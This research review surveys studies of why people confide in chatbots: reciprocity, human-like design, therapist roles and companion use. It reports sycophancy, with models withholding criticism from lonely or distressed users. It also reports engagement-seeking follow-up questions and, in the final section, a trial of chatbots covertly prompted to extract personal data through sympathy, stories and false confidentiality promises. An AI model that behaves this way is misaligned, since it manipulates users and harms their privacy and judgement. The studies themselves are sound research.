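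A later trial suggests that the chatbot's disclosure has to be relevant. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations in which 170 people discussed career worries with GPT-4o. For one group, the chatbot first asked about the worry and then played a fictional person who had been through something similar. A student hoping to work in AI research, for instance, might talk to a 26-year-old graduate who had struggled to enter the field. A second group got a chatbot that made brief, generic remarks such as "I've felt that too", and a third got one with no persona.

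When the fictional peer disclosed something deep, the user's next message was also deep 62% of the time, compared with 25% after the peer's other messages. Generic disclosures had no such effect (42.5% compared with 45.4%). The chatbot with no persona made deep disclosures too rarely for the researchers to calculate a figure. This reciprocity is therefore likely to matter much more with companion chatbots and invented characters than with ordinary assistants.

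Even the fictional peer may not have increased disclosure overall. With no persona, about 38% of users' messages were deep. If 25% of users' messages are deep after the peer's ordinary messages and 62% after its deep ones, more than a third of the peer's messages must be deep for users to reach 38%. About half must be deep to exceed the rate for the chatbot that made generic remarks. The tailored stories may have changed when people confided rather than how much. Users also chose their peer from five candidates, which may have made them like it more.

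### Human names and a human style

A human name, a face or a casual style might lead people to disclose more by making the chatbot seem like a social partner, or less by reminding them of being judged, which some hope to avoid by talking to a machine. Chen, Li and Ham (2024), in *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues*, list earlier studies in which human-like pictures increased disclosure, reduced it or made no difference. One of these, a 2015 study of a website by Sah and Peng, found that human-like pictures made people more conscious of how they appeared to others, and so less open, while human-like language made the website seem more social and people more open.

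Chen and colleagues described a hypothetical situation to participants, who said they would disclose more to a chatbot with a human-like language style than to one with a mechanical style, partly because the human-like chatbot seemed more secure. They were also more willing to disclose when the chatbot's appearance matched its language style. The experiment measured only what people said they would do.

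*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Gabriella Warren-Smith and colleagues that measured what people wrote to chatbots. Twenty-two people chatted with two identical bots, one introduced as a human research assistant called Sam and the other as "Chatbot D12". They wrote longer answers to Sam, although most suspected that both were bots. But their answers to D12 expressed stronger emotions, and they rated D12 as slightly friendlier.

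This is weak evidence, because the study had so few people and asked about fairly neutral subjects such as work and personal goals. It also seems to conflict with the experiment by Gratch and colleagues, in which people worried less about being judged if they thought nobody was controlling the virtual interviewer. Both results could be right if a human name makes people more talkative about harmless things and more guarded about embarrassing ones.

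Zhang and Zhu's experiment was ten times as large and varied how human-like the chatbot was. They started from the privacy calculus, the idea that people weigh the benefits of disclosing something against the risks. Earlier research on people's intentions had suggested that a human-like chatbot encourages disclosure by increasing trust and reducing concern about privacy. Zhang and Zhu looked at behaviour, and their results were more mixed. A human-like design made the chatbot feel less distant, but it could also cause the unease that people feel about something almost human, known as the uncanny valley. People who were more concerned about privacy disclosed less, though this tendency was weaker for highly sensitive information. Trusting the chatbot did not necessarily lead people to disclose more.

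The result about trust fits the smaller experiments, in which the paraphrasing robot and Sam both got longer answers without being trusted more. People often cite trust as a reason for confiding in a chatbot, as one of Cao and colleagues' interviewees did, but they may come up with that explanation afterwards, when the real cause was a direct question or the feeling that something was listening. Trust could still affect whether people use a chatbot at all, which an experiment that assigns everyone a chatbot can't detect.

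### The promise of a better answer

Chatbots also get personal details by offering something useful in return. Advice about a difficult manager improves if the chatbot knows what the manager did, so the user has a practical reason to explain. Cao and colleagues suggest that tailored advice may need more personal context than validation does. If so, a chatbot that helps with the problem without being especially warm could draw out more than one that only sympathizes. This would also fit the large amount of personal data that Karnam and colleagues found in conversations about emails and job applications.

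Getting more useful help is perhaps the most common reason to tell an assistant something personal, but none of the experiments above isolated it. Liang and colleagues' bot used people's tastes to choose a film for them, but did so in every group. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) comes closest. It tested chatbots that researchers had instructed to extract data, and participants responded to 84% of the direct personal questions from a chatbot that appealed to the user's own benefit and 88% from one that relied on reciprocity. A cleaner test would put the same optional question to everyone and tell only half of them that answering it will improve the advice.

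### How disclosure changes the replies

What a user has disclosed also affects how a chatbot replies. Kwok and colleagues use a method they call Trajectory-based Disclosure Evaluation, which varies the history before a fixed message. They give examples of four levels of depth. At the shallowest level, the writer mentions some sketches for a new device. At the second, they say they love working with prototypes, and at the third, they wonder whether they really want to be creative director. At the deepest level, they say that their chest tightens before they send their work and that they feel like a fraud.

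A language model played the users, acting out 42 personas that combined six topics, such as career and family, with seven kinds of vulnerability, such as a fear of abandonment. The researchers compared conversations in which the disclosures deepened step by step with ones that were deep throughout, and conversations that became shallower with ones that were shallow throughout. They then added the same test messages, one at each depth, to both histories in each comparison.

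Kwok and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, Phi-4, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 behaviours from three benchmarks. AnthroBench covers human-like behaviour and relationship building, INTIMA covers behaviour that encourages companionship or maintains boundaries, and ELEPHANT covers social sycophancy, roughly the tendency to please users instead of challenging them. History made a significant difference in 119 of 832 comparisons (14%). It mattered most for framing, meaning whether the model accepts the user's view of the situation, where 18 of 32 comparisons differed.

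Further comparisons varied one property of the history at a time, except in the last row, where depth and duration changed together:

| What differed between the histories | Comparisons | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Deepest level reached | 832 | 13 (1.6%) |
| Position of the deepest disclosure | 375 | 8 (2.1%) |
| Order of the disclosures | 832 | 6 (0.7%) |
| Average depth | 1,248 | 10 (0.8%) |
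| Depth and time spent at depth | 416 | 85 (20.4%) |

A single confession seems to matter less than a long stretch of personal talk, but the last row can't show whether this is because of depth, duration or recency.

The effects also outlast the personal talk. When the simulated user returned to shallow subjects after a deep episode, 38 combinations of model and behaviour differed from a conversation that had been shallow throughout. After four more shallow turns, 30 of them still did, and the median effect was 58% of its original size. At that rate, the effect would halve in about five turns. In one of these conversations, a student mentioned panic attacks. Several turns later, the student said only that they needed to find the project rubric. GPT-5.6 Sol advised them to stop and ground themselves if searching started another attack, which reopened the earlier subject whether or not the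 student wanted to go back to it.

A significant difference can also mean that more disclosure made the model less agreeable. In another example, a user said they were focusing on work and climbing. Qwen3-32B praised this as a smart way to manage their energy when their earlier disclosures had deepened gradually, but described it as a "shield" against what they really felt when those disclosures had been deep throughout.

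Kwok and colleagues also compared eight models with human supporters in ESConv, a 2021 collection of emotional support conversations, by matching conversations in which disclosure rose and fell in similar ways. All eight models showed more empathy, validation and agreement than the humans. On some measures, the models also differed from people mainly when the user drew back. For example, three of the eight models' framing changed differently from the humans' as disclosure deepened, but all eight models' did as it became shallower. One human supporter reassured a student who was anxious about a test, then asked only for the score once the student moved on to it. GPT-4.1 gave brisk encouragement about a tight budget early in one conversation, but responded sympathetically to the same subject after the user had confided something.

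This pattern depends on how validation is measured. On ELEPHANT's measure, four models differed from humans as disclosure deepened and seven did as it receded. On AnthroBench's measure, seven differed as disclosure deepened and four as it receded. The human and simulated conversations also covered different topics. Language models did all the scoring, which is a bigger problem for comparing a model with people than for comparing it with itself.

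In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model responded to every post twice, once as a story about somebody else and once as a message from the user. When the post came from the user, the models left out between 28% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46% (Llama 3.3) of the critical judgements they had made when it was about somebody else. Part of this gap may come from the instructions, because only the version about somebody else asked for a comment on the person's actions.

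The results for emotion don't have that problem, because the format stayed the same. Li and colleagues added a line about the user's recent feelings to the system prompt, the instructions an operator gives a model before the conversation and that users don't usually see. The share of withheld criticism rose by an average of 12.9 percentage points for loneliness and 10.3 for distress. The results were broadly similar when users disclosed the feeling themselves in an earlier message, though Claude reacted more strongly to that, with a rise of 16 points for distress.

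Joyful users also got gentler treatment, although joy had the smallest effect of the seven emotions, at 7.8 points. Much of the effect may therefore come from any mention of feelings, or even from any personal context, because the baseline had none. A note that the user had recently moved house would have been a useful control.

On 400 posts with unpopular opinions, users' negative emotions mostly made the models avoid taking a position, which Li and colleagues call evasive sycophancy. GPT-4o disagreed with only about 38 of these posts when it judged them as a stranger's. Among those posts, the share on which it took no side rose by 58 percentage points when the user was distressed. The seven models differed widely and all date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures may not hold for current models.

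### A possible feedback loop

Together, these results suggest a loop. A user confides something, the chatbot becomes warmer and less critical, the user feels understood and confides more, and the next reply is warmer still. Li and colleagues similarly propose that people who feel understood or validated are more likely to keep talking and disclose more, but they couldn't test this because their experiments had no users.

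There is better evidence that disclosure affects a chatbot's replies than that the replies affect disclosure. It comes from experiments with simulated users and Reddit posts, and from a trial with real people by Oh and colleagues. In that trial, GPT-4o without a persona showed empathy in 91% of its replies to deep disclosures and 63% of its replies to other messages. When it played a fictional peer, the figures were 90% and 54%.

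The effect of replies on disclosure is less certain. Tran and colleagues found that attentive listening leads to longer answers, but their robot followed the same listening instructions whatever people confided. None of these studies tested whether the changes that disclosure causes in a chatbot's replies, such as withheld criticism, lead people to say more, and Kwok and colleagues leave the question to future research. Such changes may well not have this effect, since some of Cao and colleagues' interviewees disliked sympathy that replaced help, and an evasive reply gives a user little to respond to.

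Even if both effects are real, the loop need not spiral. Suppose that each extra deep disclosure leads, through the chatbot's reply, to an average of *r* further ones. Those lead to more in turn, and the total is

r + r² + r³ + … = r / (1 − r)

as long as *r* is less than 1. Disclosure escalates without limit only if *r* is 1 or more.

The trial by Oh and colleagues provides a rough illustration. In conversations with the fictional peer, an empathic reply was 36 percentage points more likely after a deep disclosure by the user, and a deep reply from the user was 37 points more likely after a deep disclosure by the peer. If empathy drew people out as much as the peer's own disclosures did, *r* would be 0.364 × 0.371, or about 0.14. A hundred extra disclosures would then lead to about sixteen more, which is a noticeable increase but not a spiral. This calculation assumes that both differences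 are causal, but the trial can't establish that because it didn't randomly assign what came before each message.

Ordinary use doesn't seem to produce a spiral of disclosure either. Zaman and Garimella found that people disclosed personal details at a nearly steady rate throughout their history with ChatGPT. In the long conversations that Mollaeefar and colleagues studied, the number of disclosures barely changed until the last quarter. These averages could still hide a spiral that affected only a few users, or only conversations with companion chatbots.

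To measure the effect of the loop between disclosure and warmth, researchers would have to break it. Half of the participants could use an ordinary chatbot, which becomes warmer when they confide in it. The other half could use one that is equally warm on average, but whose warmth doesn't depend on what they disclose. If the loop matters, people should confide more deeply in the ordinary chatbot as the conversation goes on. If the two groups confide equally, warmth may still draw people out, but the loop has no additional effect.

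## What changes when the chatbot plays a therapist or another confidant?

Giving a chatbot the role of therapist may affect what people disclose less than one would expect. People readily confide in ordinary assistants, and no published experiment seems to have compared what people disclose to the same chatbot with and without the role. The evidence that confiding in a chatbot helps people is somewhat better, but it comes mostly from small studies and from chatbots that do much more than listen.

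### ELIZA and the DOCTOR script

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the first chatbot, ELIZA, in the mid-1960s. It produced replies using a script, which listed keywords and rules for turning a typed sentence into an answer. The script that made it famous, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who keeps clients talking by reflecting their own words back to them.

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, split the sentence around it and put the pieces back together as a reply. It could turn any sentence that began "I am" into a question that began "How long have you been" and ended with the user's own words. If the user typed "It seems that you hate me", the program took the word between "you" and "me" and asked what made them think it hated them. It could always respond to a statement by asking for more, without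 understanding what the user was talking about.

Some rules also moved people from the general to the particular. Weizenbaum ranked the keyword "everybody" above "I" because people who complain about everybody often have somebody specific in mind. If a user typed that everybody laughed at them, the program could ask who in particular they meant. In the paper's sample conversation, a woman complains that men are always bugging "us" about something. The program asks for a specific example, and she replies that her boyfriend made her come here. Two messages later, she says she is unhappy. Jacobsen and colleagues tried out the same idiographic probe, a request for an example, in surveys nearly sixty years later.

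Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes there is a reason for asking. The program could therefore ask questions instead of answering them, and Weizenbaum didn't have to store any facts about boats. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) wrote that one of DOCTOR's main aims was to keep the conversation going, even if it had to conceal its misunderstandings. Readers supply the continuity in the sample conversation themselves. As he pointed out, every reply except the last responds only to the message just before it.

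The same paper contains the most famous story about ELIZA. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program and knew it was a machine, asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. In his 1976 book, excerpted in avdi.codes' *012 Computer Power and Human Reason* (2023), Weizenbaum recalls that when he suggested he might examine everyone's conversations with the program, people accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, users still felt intimacy with ELIZA after he explained that the program understood nothing. Most of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed about modern chatbots combined openness and disbelief in the same way.

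The Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program* describes a visiting computer scientist named Yershov who confided in the program even with the writer Pamela McCorduck and others looking on. He typed that he was tired from travelling and being away from home, and when the program asked about his family, he shared his worries about his wife and children.

These are anecdotes, and some of the confessions may have been acting, because Weizenbaum told new users to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist and to stay in the role of a patient throughout. In *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, Berry and Ciston (2024) compared several versions of the sample conversation and concluded that somebody had tidied up the text before publication. The woman hopes to get along with her father in an archived version from March 1965, but with her mother in the published one. Berry and Ciston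 add that later writers often confuse this woman with the secretary, though all that is known about the secretary's conversation is that she wanted to have it alone.

### What a therapist's role might add today

A user can now ask a chatbot to act as a therapist, an operator can assign it that role in the system prompt, or a platform can offer therapists among its characters. Modern chatbots know enough about most subjects that they don't need the role to hide their ignorance. If the role affects disclosure, it must do so through what users expect. They may expect to do most of the telling while the chatbot asks questions, and they may assume that it will keep their secrets. They may also feel free to mention things they are ashamed of, since people do that in therapy.

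Researchers have tested some of these ingredients outside therapy. In Tran and colleagues' experiment with a robot, attentive listening led to longer answers but hardly more intimate ones. Confiding in people is one of the better-supported ways of getting them to open up, and Lee's chatbot and Oh and colleagues' fictional peer both relied on it. A conventional therapist says little about their own life, so this evidence suggests that a chatbot playing one must forgo a technique that a chatbot playing a friend can use.

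The effect of expecting confidentiality is still unsettled. Lee's participants kept disclosing as deeply to the chatbot after sharing their answers with a mental health professional, although it seems obvious that people say more when they expect secrecy.

Experiments on shame, such as Gratch and colleagues', compare machines with people rather than chatbots in a therapist role with chatbots in an assistant role. *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* cites a workplace study in which employees preferred AI counsellors to human ones for disclosing stress or anxiety. Both counsellors had the same role, so the preference must have been for the machine.

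A therapist persona may also add little if an ordinary assistant already comes across as less judgemental than a professional. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) put 90 questions that people had posted to a counselling website to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, without instructing the models to act as therapists. Then 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists rated these answers and ones that therapists had written on the site, without knowing which were which. Both groups found the chatbots' answers clearer, more supportive and more respectful. However, therapists aren't trained to produce single written answers like these, and 74% of participants said they would still rather go to a human therapist for help.

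A professional title can even lower people's opinion of a chatbot. *From robots to chatbots*, a review of research on how people interact with AI, describes an experiment in which people judged an "expert" chatbot more harshly if its feedback was generic, while a non-expert that gave personal feedback exceeded their expectations. That experiment measured people's ratings of the chatbots, not how much they disclosed. Another experiment in the review measured disclosure in a counselling session and found that people disclosed less when the chatbot had a visual interface cue. But every participant had a counsellor of some kind, so the experiment doesn't show whether that role affects disclosure.

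Researchers could easily run the missing experiment by giving one model three system prompts (therapist, friend and plain assistant), having it ask the same questions in each role, and comparing how much people confide beyond what the questions require. The questions need to be the same because a model playing a therapist will probably ask more of them, and questions draw out detail in any role.

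### Using an ordinary chatbot for therapy

Many people already treat assistants as therapists. *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (Shah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 48.7% of people who had a mental health diagnosis and used language models had turned to them for support or therapy-related goals. It also cites Anthropic's figure that psychotherapy and counselling make up about 0.34% of conversations with its model Claude. The two figures can both be true, because at that rate somebody who has 300 conversations a year would have about one that resembles counselling, which would be enough to answer yes in the survey.

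In August and September 2024, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health at least once a month (*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, 2025). They left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment material to avoid attracting people who already worried about it.

About half of the participants said they couldn't afford professional help or couldn't get it for other reasons. Some did not want therapy at all. One student was looking for "things that didn't feel like therapy", and another participant felt his everyday troubles did not call for a counsellor. People like these might find a chatbot less inviting if it introduced itself as a therapist.

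They could also assume, without prompting from the chatbot, that a therapist's rules applied. Seven of the 21 believed that what they typed was covered by laws such as HIPAA, which protects medical records in the United States but generally does not cover these conversations. One reasoned that a chatbot with a database of research should follow the same procedures and laws. Another had always signed confidentiality documents with therapists and supposed she had accepted something similar when she agreed to ChatGPT's terms. The subject of the conversation, or the kindness of the replies, seems to have been enough to make them expect confidentiality.

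It is less clear whether this belief made anyone more open. Of the 21 participants, 17 admitted they had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used their data, and none wanted to stop using their chatbot. If people who expect protection confide about as much as people who don't know whether they have it, correcting the mistaken belief may not change what they say.

Kwesi and colleagues' main idea is "intangible vulnerability". People recognise that what they confide is deeply personal, but they struggle to imagine how anyone could use it to cause harm, so they guard it less carefully than a card number or an address. One man talked to a chatbot about struggles with his weight that he didn't want to burden his wife with. His main worry about hackers was that they might get his credit card details or find out about his children's school. He thought the rest of his life was too ordinary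 to interest anybody.

Other participants fit the idea less well. Thirteen of the 21 worried that employers, insurers or other outsiders might get hold of their conversations, and one feared that she could lose a loan or a job because of it. Another said that the deeper she went into her feelings, the less safe she felt, but that the benefits outweighed the risks. These people could imagine a harm, but Kwesi and colleagues say that such worries were often vague and seldom led to precautions, whereas people who thought about hackers often left out their names and other identifying details. Intangible vulnerability therefore seems to describe what people do about a risk better than whether they see it. Doing nothing isn't necessarily a mistake either, because seven participants said that relief now mattered more to them than a distant harm, and a well-informed person could make the same choice.

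Ten participants withheld or disguised personal details as a precaution, and said this made them feel far more comfortable disclosing emotions. One said she shared most of her thoughts as long as she removed anything identifiable. Removing a name may therefore lead to a deeper conversation, and the remaining details may still be enough to identify the person. All of this is self-reported, since Kwesi and colleagues did not look at any conversations.

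### Disclosing more than the problem requires

*Therapeutic AI and the Hidden Risks of Over-Disclosure* (Anvari and Wehbe, 2025) discusses people who tell a mental health chatbot things unrelated to their main concern. The researchers say they have seen this repeatedly in their laboratory's work on mental health education, and they attribute it to misplaced trust, ignorance of the risks and a conversational style that creates a false sense of privacy. They give no counts or comparison with another kind of chatbot, so this is an informed observation and not yet a finding. They propose software that would warn users as they type, and they describe a plan for testing it.

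It is harder to call a detail irrelevant in therapy than in a request for help with an email. Somebody's remark about their father could be related to their insomnia, and finding such connections is part of what therapy is for. This is why DOCTOR's question about boats worked. A patient who accepts that anything might be relevant has no obvious point at which to stop disclosing.

Anvari and Wehbe's categories could reproduce a misjudgement that Kwesi and colleagues describe in users. They class general feelings, such as having been anxious today, as safe to disclose, and a mention of "my friend Sarah" as personal. Their high-risk category is for content that is potentially harmful or suggests a crisis. A long account of someone's fears with no names in it could therefore be ranked as safer to disclose than a friend's name.

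### Drifting into the role

A chatbot often becomes a confidant without anyone assigning it that role. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. All gave an initial interview, and subsets of seven or eight also kept diaries for four weeks, joined focus groups or gave exit interviews. Most had started with practical tasks, such as work, assignments or planning, and had moved on to relationship advice, venting and reflection without deciding to. One participant could not remember how the change had begun and noticed it only when a conversation left them upset. Vecchione and colleagues call this relational drift, a term from earlier work.

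This sounds like progressive self-disclosure over months, but the sample would make it look common even if it were rare. The study excluded anyone who had used ChatGPT for years without confiding in it. And since most people first try a chatbot for practical reasons, almost any group of people who confide in one will remember starting that way. The steady pace of disclosure that Zaman and Garimella found is also evidence against widespread drift, though the drift could still be real for the people in this study, who may be a small minority of users.

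Participants shared intimate details, including diagnoses, traumas, conflicts with partners and money troubles, often while using the chatbot for something else. One spoke of "a complete lack of judgment or recourse" for honest thoughts, and another couldn't help feeling judged by people even when they weren't judging. Several didn't want to be the friend who always has problems. A chatbot doesn't get tired of complaints, whether or not it plays a therapist.

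Participants also noticed how hard it was to end a conversation. One complained that every chat ended with a series of questions, another that the chatbot "won't let you have the last word". When a third told it to stop asking questions, it still replied, saying that it wouldn't bother them any more. Sessions in the diaries lasted from fifteen minutes to four hours. The intervals between human therapy sessions give clients time to think and to practise coping, whereas a chatbot that always asks another question makes it easy to keep confiding without a break.

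Vecchione and colleagues attribute this to companies that design chatbots for engagement rather than wellbeing. The users they interviewed suspected such a motive, but interviews with users can't establish why a model ends its replies with questions. Clinicians sometimes want models to do this. Shah and colleagues asked four mental health professionals to list the elements of a minimally adequate reply to someone in crisis, and one of the five elements was an invitation to keep talking. They also tested six models from 2025 or earlier on statements about suicide, violence and abuse, and criticised several for not sustaining the conversation enough. The same closing question can therefore be good care for someone in danger but unwelcome to someone who has spent all evening going over a quarrel.

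### Friends, partners and invented characters

*How Do Fans Use AI Social Chatbots?* reports that the number of companion chatbots grew by 700% between 2022 and 2025 and was still rising in 2026. Unlike therapy, a friendship doesn't start from a particular problem or have an agreed end. Skjuve and colleagues studied 18 Replika users, and *Replika in the Metaverse* links the users' deepening disclosure to their growing trust. It also cites another small study, in which Xie and Pentina saw possible therapeutic uses but warned of addiction and harm to users' real relationships.

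One man in Vecchione and colleagues' study had built a romantic partner out of ChatGPT. He knew that it was a program and didn't care about him, but his heart still beat faster when he talked to it. After OpenAI withdrew the model GPT-4o, he found that the persona would no longer discuss things it used to. He tried to recreate it on another platform, but the result was "a xerox of a Xerox". People who disclose a great deal to a human confidant usually have someone who remembers it, but after months of confiding in the chatbot, he had no one who did.

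*Personally speaking* found strong evidence that people also disclose personal things to a task-oriented assistant, so a chatbot may not need to play a confidant for people to open up. The conversations in which they did so tended to be longer and to contain more "I" statements.

Fiction gives people a way to confide without admitting it. One of Kwesi and colleagues' participants asks the chatbot for a story about a 65-year-old woman in a book, then interacts with it almost as if the woman were somebody else. She says this depersonalises the conversation. The paper lists her as a woman aged 65 to 74. Because the character shares her sex, approximate age and troubles, the story protects her feelings better than it hides her identity.

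Cases like hers are also hard for researchers to label. A model that ignores what users say in character, like the one in *The Rise of AI Companions*, would miss everything this woman confides. Counting all role-play as disclosure would be worse, and researchers often can't tell from a transcript alone which details are real. Weizenbaum created the same uncertainty in the 1960s by telling people to pretend to be patients.

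### The good that confiding can do

Talking therapy depends on disclosure, because a therapist cannot help with a problem the client never mentions. A chatbot that makes it easier to describe a shameful problem may therefore be useful. Vecchione and colleagues' participants valued having a listener at any hour, at little or no cost. Some said it helped them put their emotions into words, and one felt much less lonely.

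The best-known experiment on the benefits of confiding in a chatbot is by Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018). One of the three explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* that existing theory did not clearly predict whether it would be better than, worse than or the same as confiding in a person. A chatbot might relieve the fear of judgement, but its sympathy might not help. The researchers randomly assigned 98 people to discuss either their feelings or facts online, with a partner they believed to be a chatbot or a person. According to *Replika in the Metaverse*, people who thought they were talking to a chatbot got as many emotional, relational and psychological benefits as those who thought they were talking to a person. The benefits came from disclosing feelings rather than facts, much as closeness did in Laurenceau and colleagues' diaries.

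The experiment varied what people believed about their partner, so it shows that the label "chatbot" need not spoil the benefit. It doesn't show that a real chatbot's replies help as much as a person's. Also, "as many benefits" is a strong conclusion to draw from 98 people. If they were evenly divided among the four conditions, each had about 25. A comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for a single conversation, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate disadvantage for chatbots.

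Trials of therapy chatbots measure symptoms rather than how people feel after one conversation. *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* cites two trials of older, scripted chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy. Users in one trial had less anxiety and low mood than a control group, and students in the other had less anxiety after eight weeks. In a randomised trial by Heinz and colleagues (2025), symptoms of depression and anxiety fell further among people given a generative chatbot designed for treatment than among those on a waiting list. Vecchione and colleagues caution that company employees with a financial stake carried out several of the early studies, and that few of the newer systems have been clinically tested.

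Even the good trials provide little evidence about disclosure itself. Cognitive behavioural therapy includes exercises, such as questioning a negative thought, that could help somebody who confides almost nothing. A comparison with a waiting list measures the combined effect of the exercises, the attention and the confiding. The results also don't apply to general-purpose assistants, which have no treatment plan and usually no clinician supervising them.

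Therapists also challenge what people disclose, which assistants often fail to do. The models that Li and colleagues tested challenged users less when they were lonely or distressed, though these users might most need another view of their situation. One of Vecchione and colleagues' participants said that the chatbot's constant questions during a bad period "really made me spiral worse". Talking to a human therapist resolved the matter.

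## How well does a chatbot built to extract personal details succeed?

Researchers have built chatbots with hidden instructions to collect personal details, and nearly everyone who talks to the most successful ones reveals something. Much of this success seems to come simply from asking questions, which ordinary assistants do too. Making the chatbot warmer didn't increase the number of details people revealed in the main trial, but it made them less suspicious and probably more truthful.

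### A trial with twelve chatbots

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial with 502 people. They combined three open models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B) with four system prompts to make twelve chatbots, and each participant talked to one. The ordinary version only had instructions to converse. The direct version openly asked for personal information throughout, and the user-benefit version helped with whatever the person wanted before asking. The reciprocal version also sympathised, promised confidentiality and told short stories about other people's experiences to encourage users to share their own.

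Participants could talk about anything they liked. The researchers told them only that the study was about their experience with the chatbot, then explained the study's real purpose and let them withdraw their data. Each person received $4 for about 20 minutes.

The researchers counted disclosures by having a language model, NuExtract, search each conversation for 103 kinds of personal information. One researcher also labelled 60 conversations by hand, and those labels agreed well with NuExtract's (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). A hobby and an illness count equally in this total, so the total measures the breadth of disclosure far better than its depth. People most often revealed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health or income.

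| Version | Details collected | Trust | Confirmed cases of false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fewest, mostly close to zero | High | 3 |
| Direct | Most, level with user-benefit | Lower than ordinary and reciprocal | 16 |
| User-benefit | Most, level with direct | Lower than ordinary | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Fewer than direct and user-benefit, but far more than ordinary | About the same as ordinary | 4 |

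The reciprocal version gathered significantly less personal information than the direct and user-benefit versions. Zhan and colleagues call it the most effective, which is misleading if it suggests that it gathered the most. Its advantage was that people hardly noticed what it was doing. They considered its questions about as relevant and justified as the ordinary chatbot's, but thought the direct and user-benefit versions asked for too much and posed a greater risk to their privacy. A few participants objected to the reciprocal version's stories as inauthentic coming from a machine, but none complained about its supportive manner.

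In 85% of its conversations, the ordinary chatbot rarely asked for personal data, while the other three versions asked often, and about equally often. The trial therefore mostly compares chatbots that often ask with one that rarely does, so it is good evidence that people answer personal questions from a chatbot, but weaker evidence that any particular form of persuasion works. The direct version had no persuasive strategy, yet it collected about as much personal data as the user-benefit version. However, these two versions were more alike than the researchers intended, because the direct version helped people before asking in 54% of its conversations, without being instructed to.

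The differences between models also suggest that asking for personal data matters most to how much a chatbot collects. Mistral 7B collected the least. It usually asked for personal data in the first two or three exchanges, then gradually shifted to just answering the user's questions. Llama 3 70B collected the most, perhaps because it asked several questions at a time. Some participants found this overwhelming, and one replied, "Those are a lot of questions, one at a time maybe?"

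### The claim of "12.5 times"

King's College London's press release about the trial, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), states that malicious chatbots can get people to reveal up to 12.5 times more personal information, but it doesn't include the calculation. The figure is not in Zhan and colleagues' conference slides, and their paper shows the amounts in a chart without giving the average for each group in the text.

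Even if the figure is correct, it is a poor measure of the effect. The ordinary chatbot's totals were mostly close to zero, so small changes in them change the ratio a lot. If the malicious chatbot collects an average of ten details and the ordinary one collects half a detail, the ratio is 20. If the ordinary one averages one detail instead, the ratio falls to 10, although the malicious chatbot still collects ten.

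### Lying to a nosy chatbot

People who talked to the direct and user-benefit versions were more likely to say afterwards that they had given false or incomplete answers. To check these reports, Zhan and colleagues took 70 people who admitted giving false information and 70 who said they had been truthful, and compared what they had told the chatbot with the records of Prolific, the website used to recruit them. They could make the comparison for 61 people, 57 of whom had been honest about whether they had lied.

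The researchers confirmed 40 cases of lying, 33 of them in conversations with the direct or user-benefit version. The low number for the ordinary chatbot means little, because it collected so few details to check. The reciprocal version's low number is more informative, since people told it a lot.

This complicates the ranking of the chatbots, because NuExtract counted invented details along with real ones. Without the false answers, the direct and user-benefit versions would probably have a smaller lead over the reciprocal version, or possibly none. The researchers couldn't determine this, because they could check only basic facts such as age, country and employment, and only for some of the participants.

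Many people lied about facts that Prolific already held and the researchers could see, so they were more likely reacting to the chatbot's questions than hiding from the researchers. A false answer has an advantage over a refusal because the conversation continues and the user still gets help.

A false name and age offer limited protection, though, because they don't disguise the story a person tells about their life. Zhan and colleagues had hoped to publish the conversations with identifying details removed, but decided against it because a sequence of jobs and dates could still be enough to find someone.

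False answers are also a problem for research on chat logs, because software that looks for personal details can't detect a plausible lie. This should matter less in ordinary use, since people who want help with a real problem have a reason to describe it accurately.

### Chatbots compared with web forms

Zhan and colleagues also recruited 50 new people and offered them a web form before a promised chat. The form had fields for 14 standard facts, such as age, religion and income, and a box for anything else that might make the chat more personal. Only 12 people (24%) entered anything. The three who completed every field all gave false information.

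The researchers compared the form with their two most successful chatbots, the user-benefit and reciprocal versions running on Llama 3 70B. Of the people who used the user-benefit chatbot, 39 out of 40 revealed something personal, as did 40 out of 43 who used the reciprocal one. People also told the chatbots more than they wrote on the form. The form's open box drew three short remarks, including one about liking country music, while someone who asked the reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice went on to say that they had met their partner at 16 and that their mother still opposed the marriage.

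The true gap is probably smaller, because the comparison favours the chatbots in several ways. The researchers did not assign people to the form or the chatbots at random, and they chose the two best of nine malicious chatbots. The form had a button for continuing without giving any information, while people talking to a chatbot had to ignore its questions or refuse to answer. In the main trial, the researchers excluded 30 people who had barely interacted with their chatbot, but they kept everyone who skipped the form.

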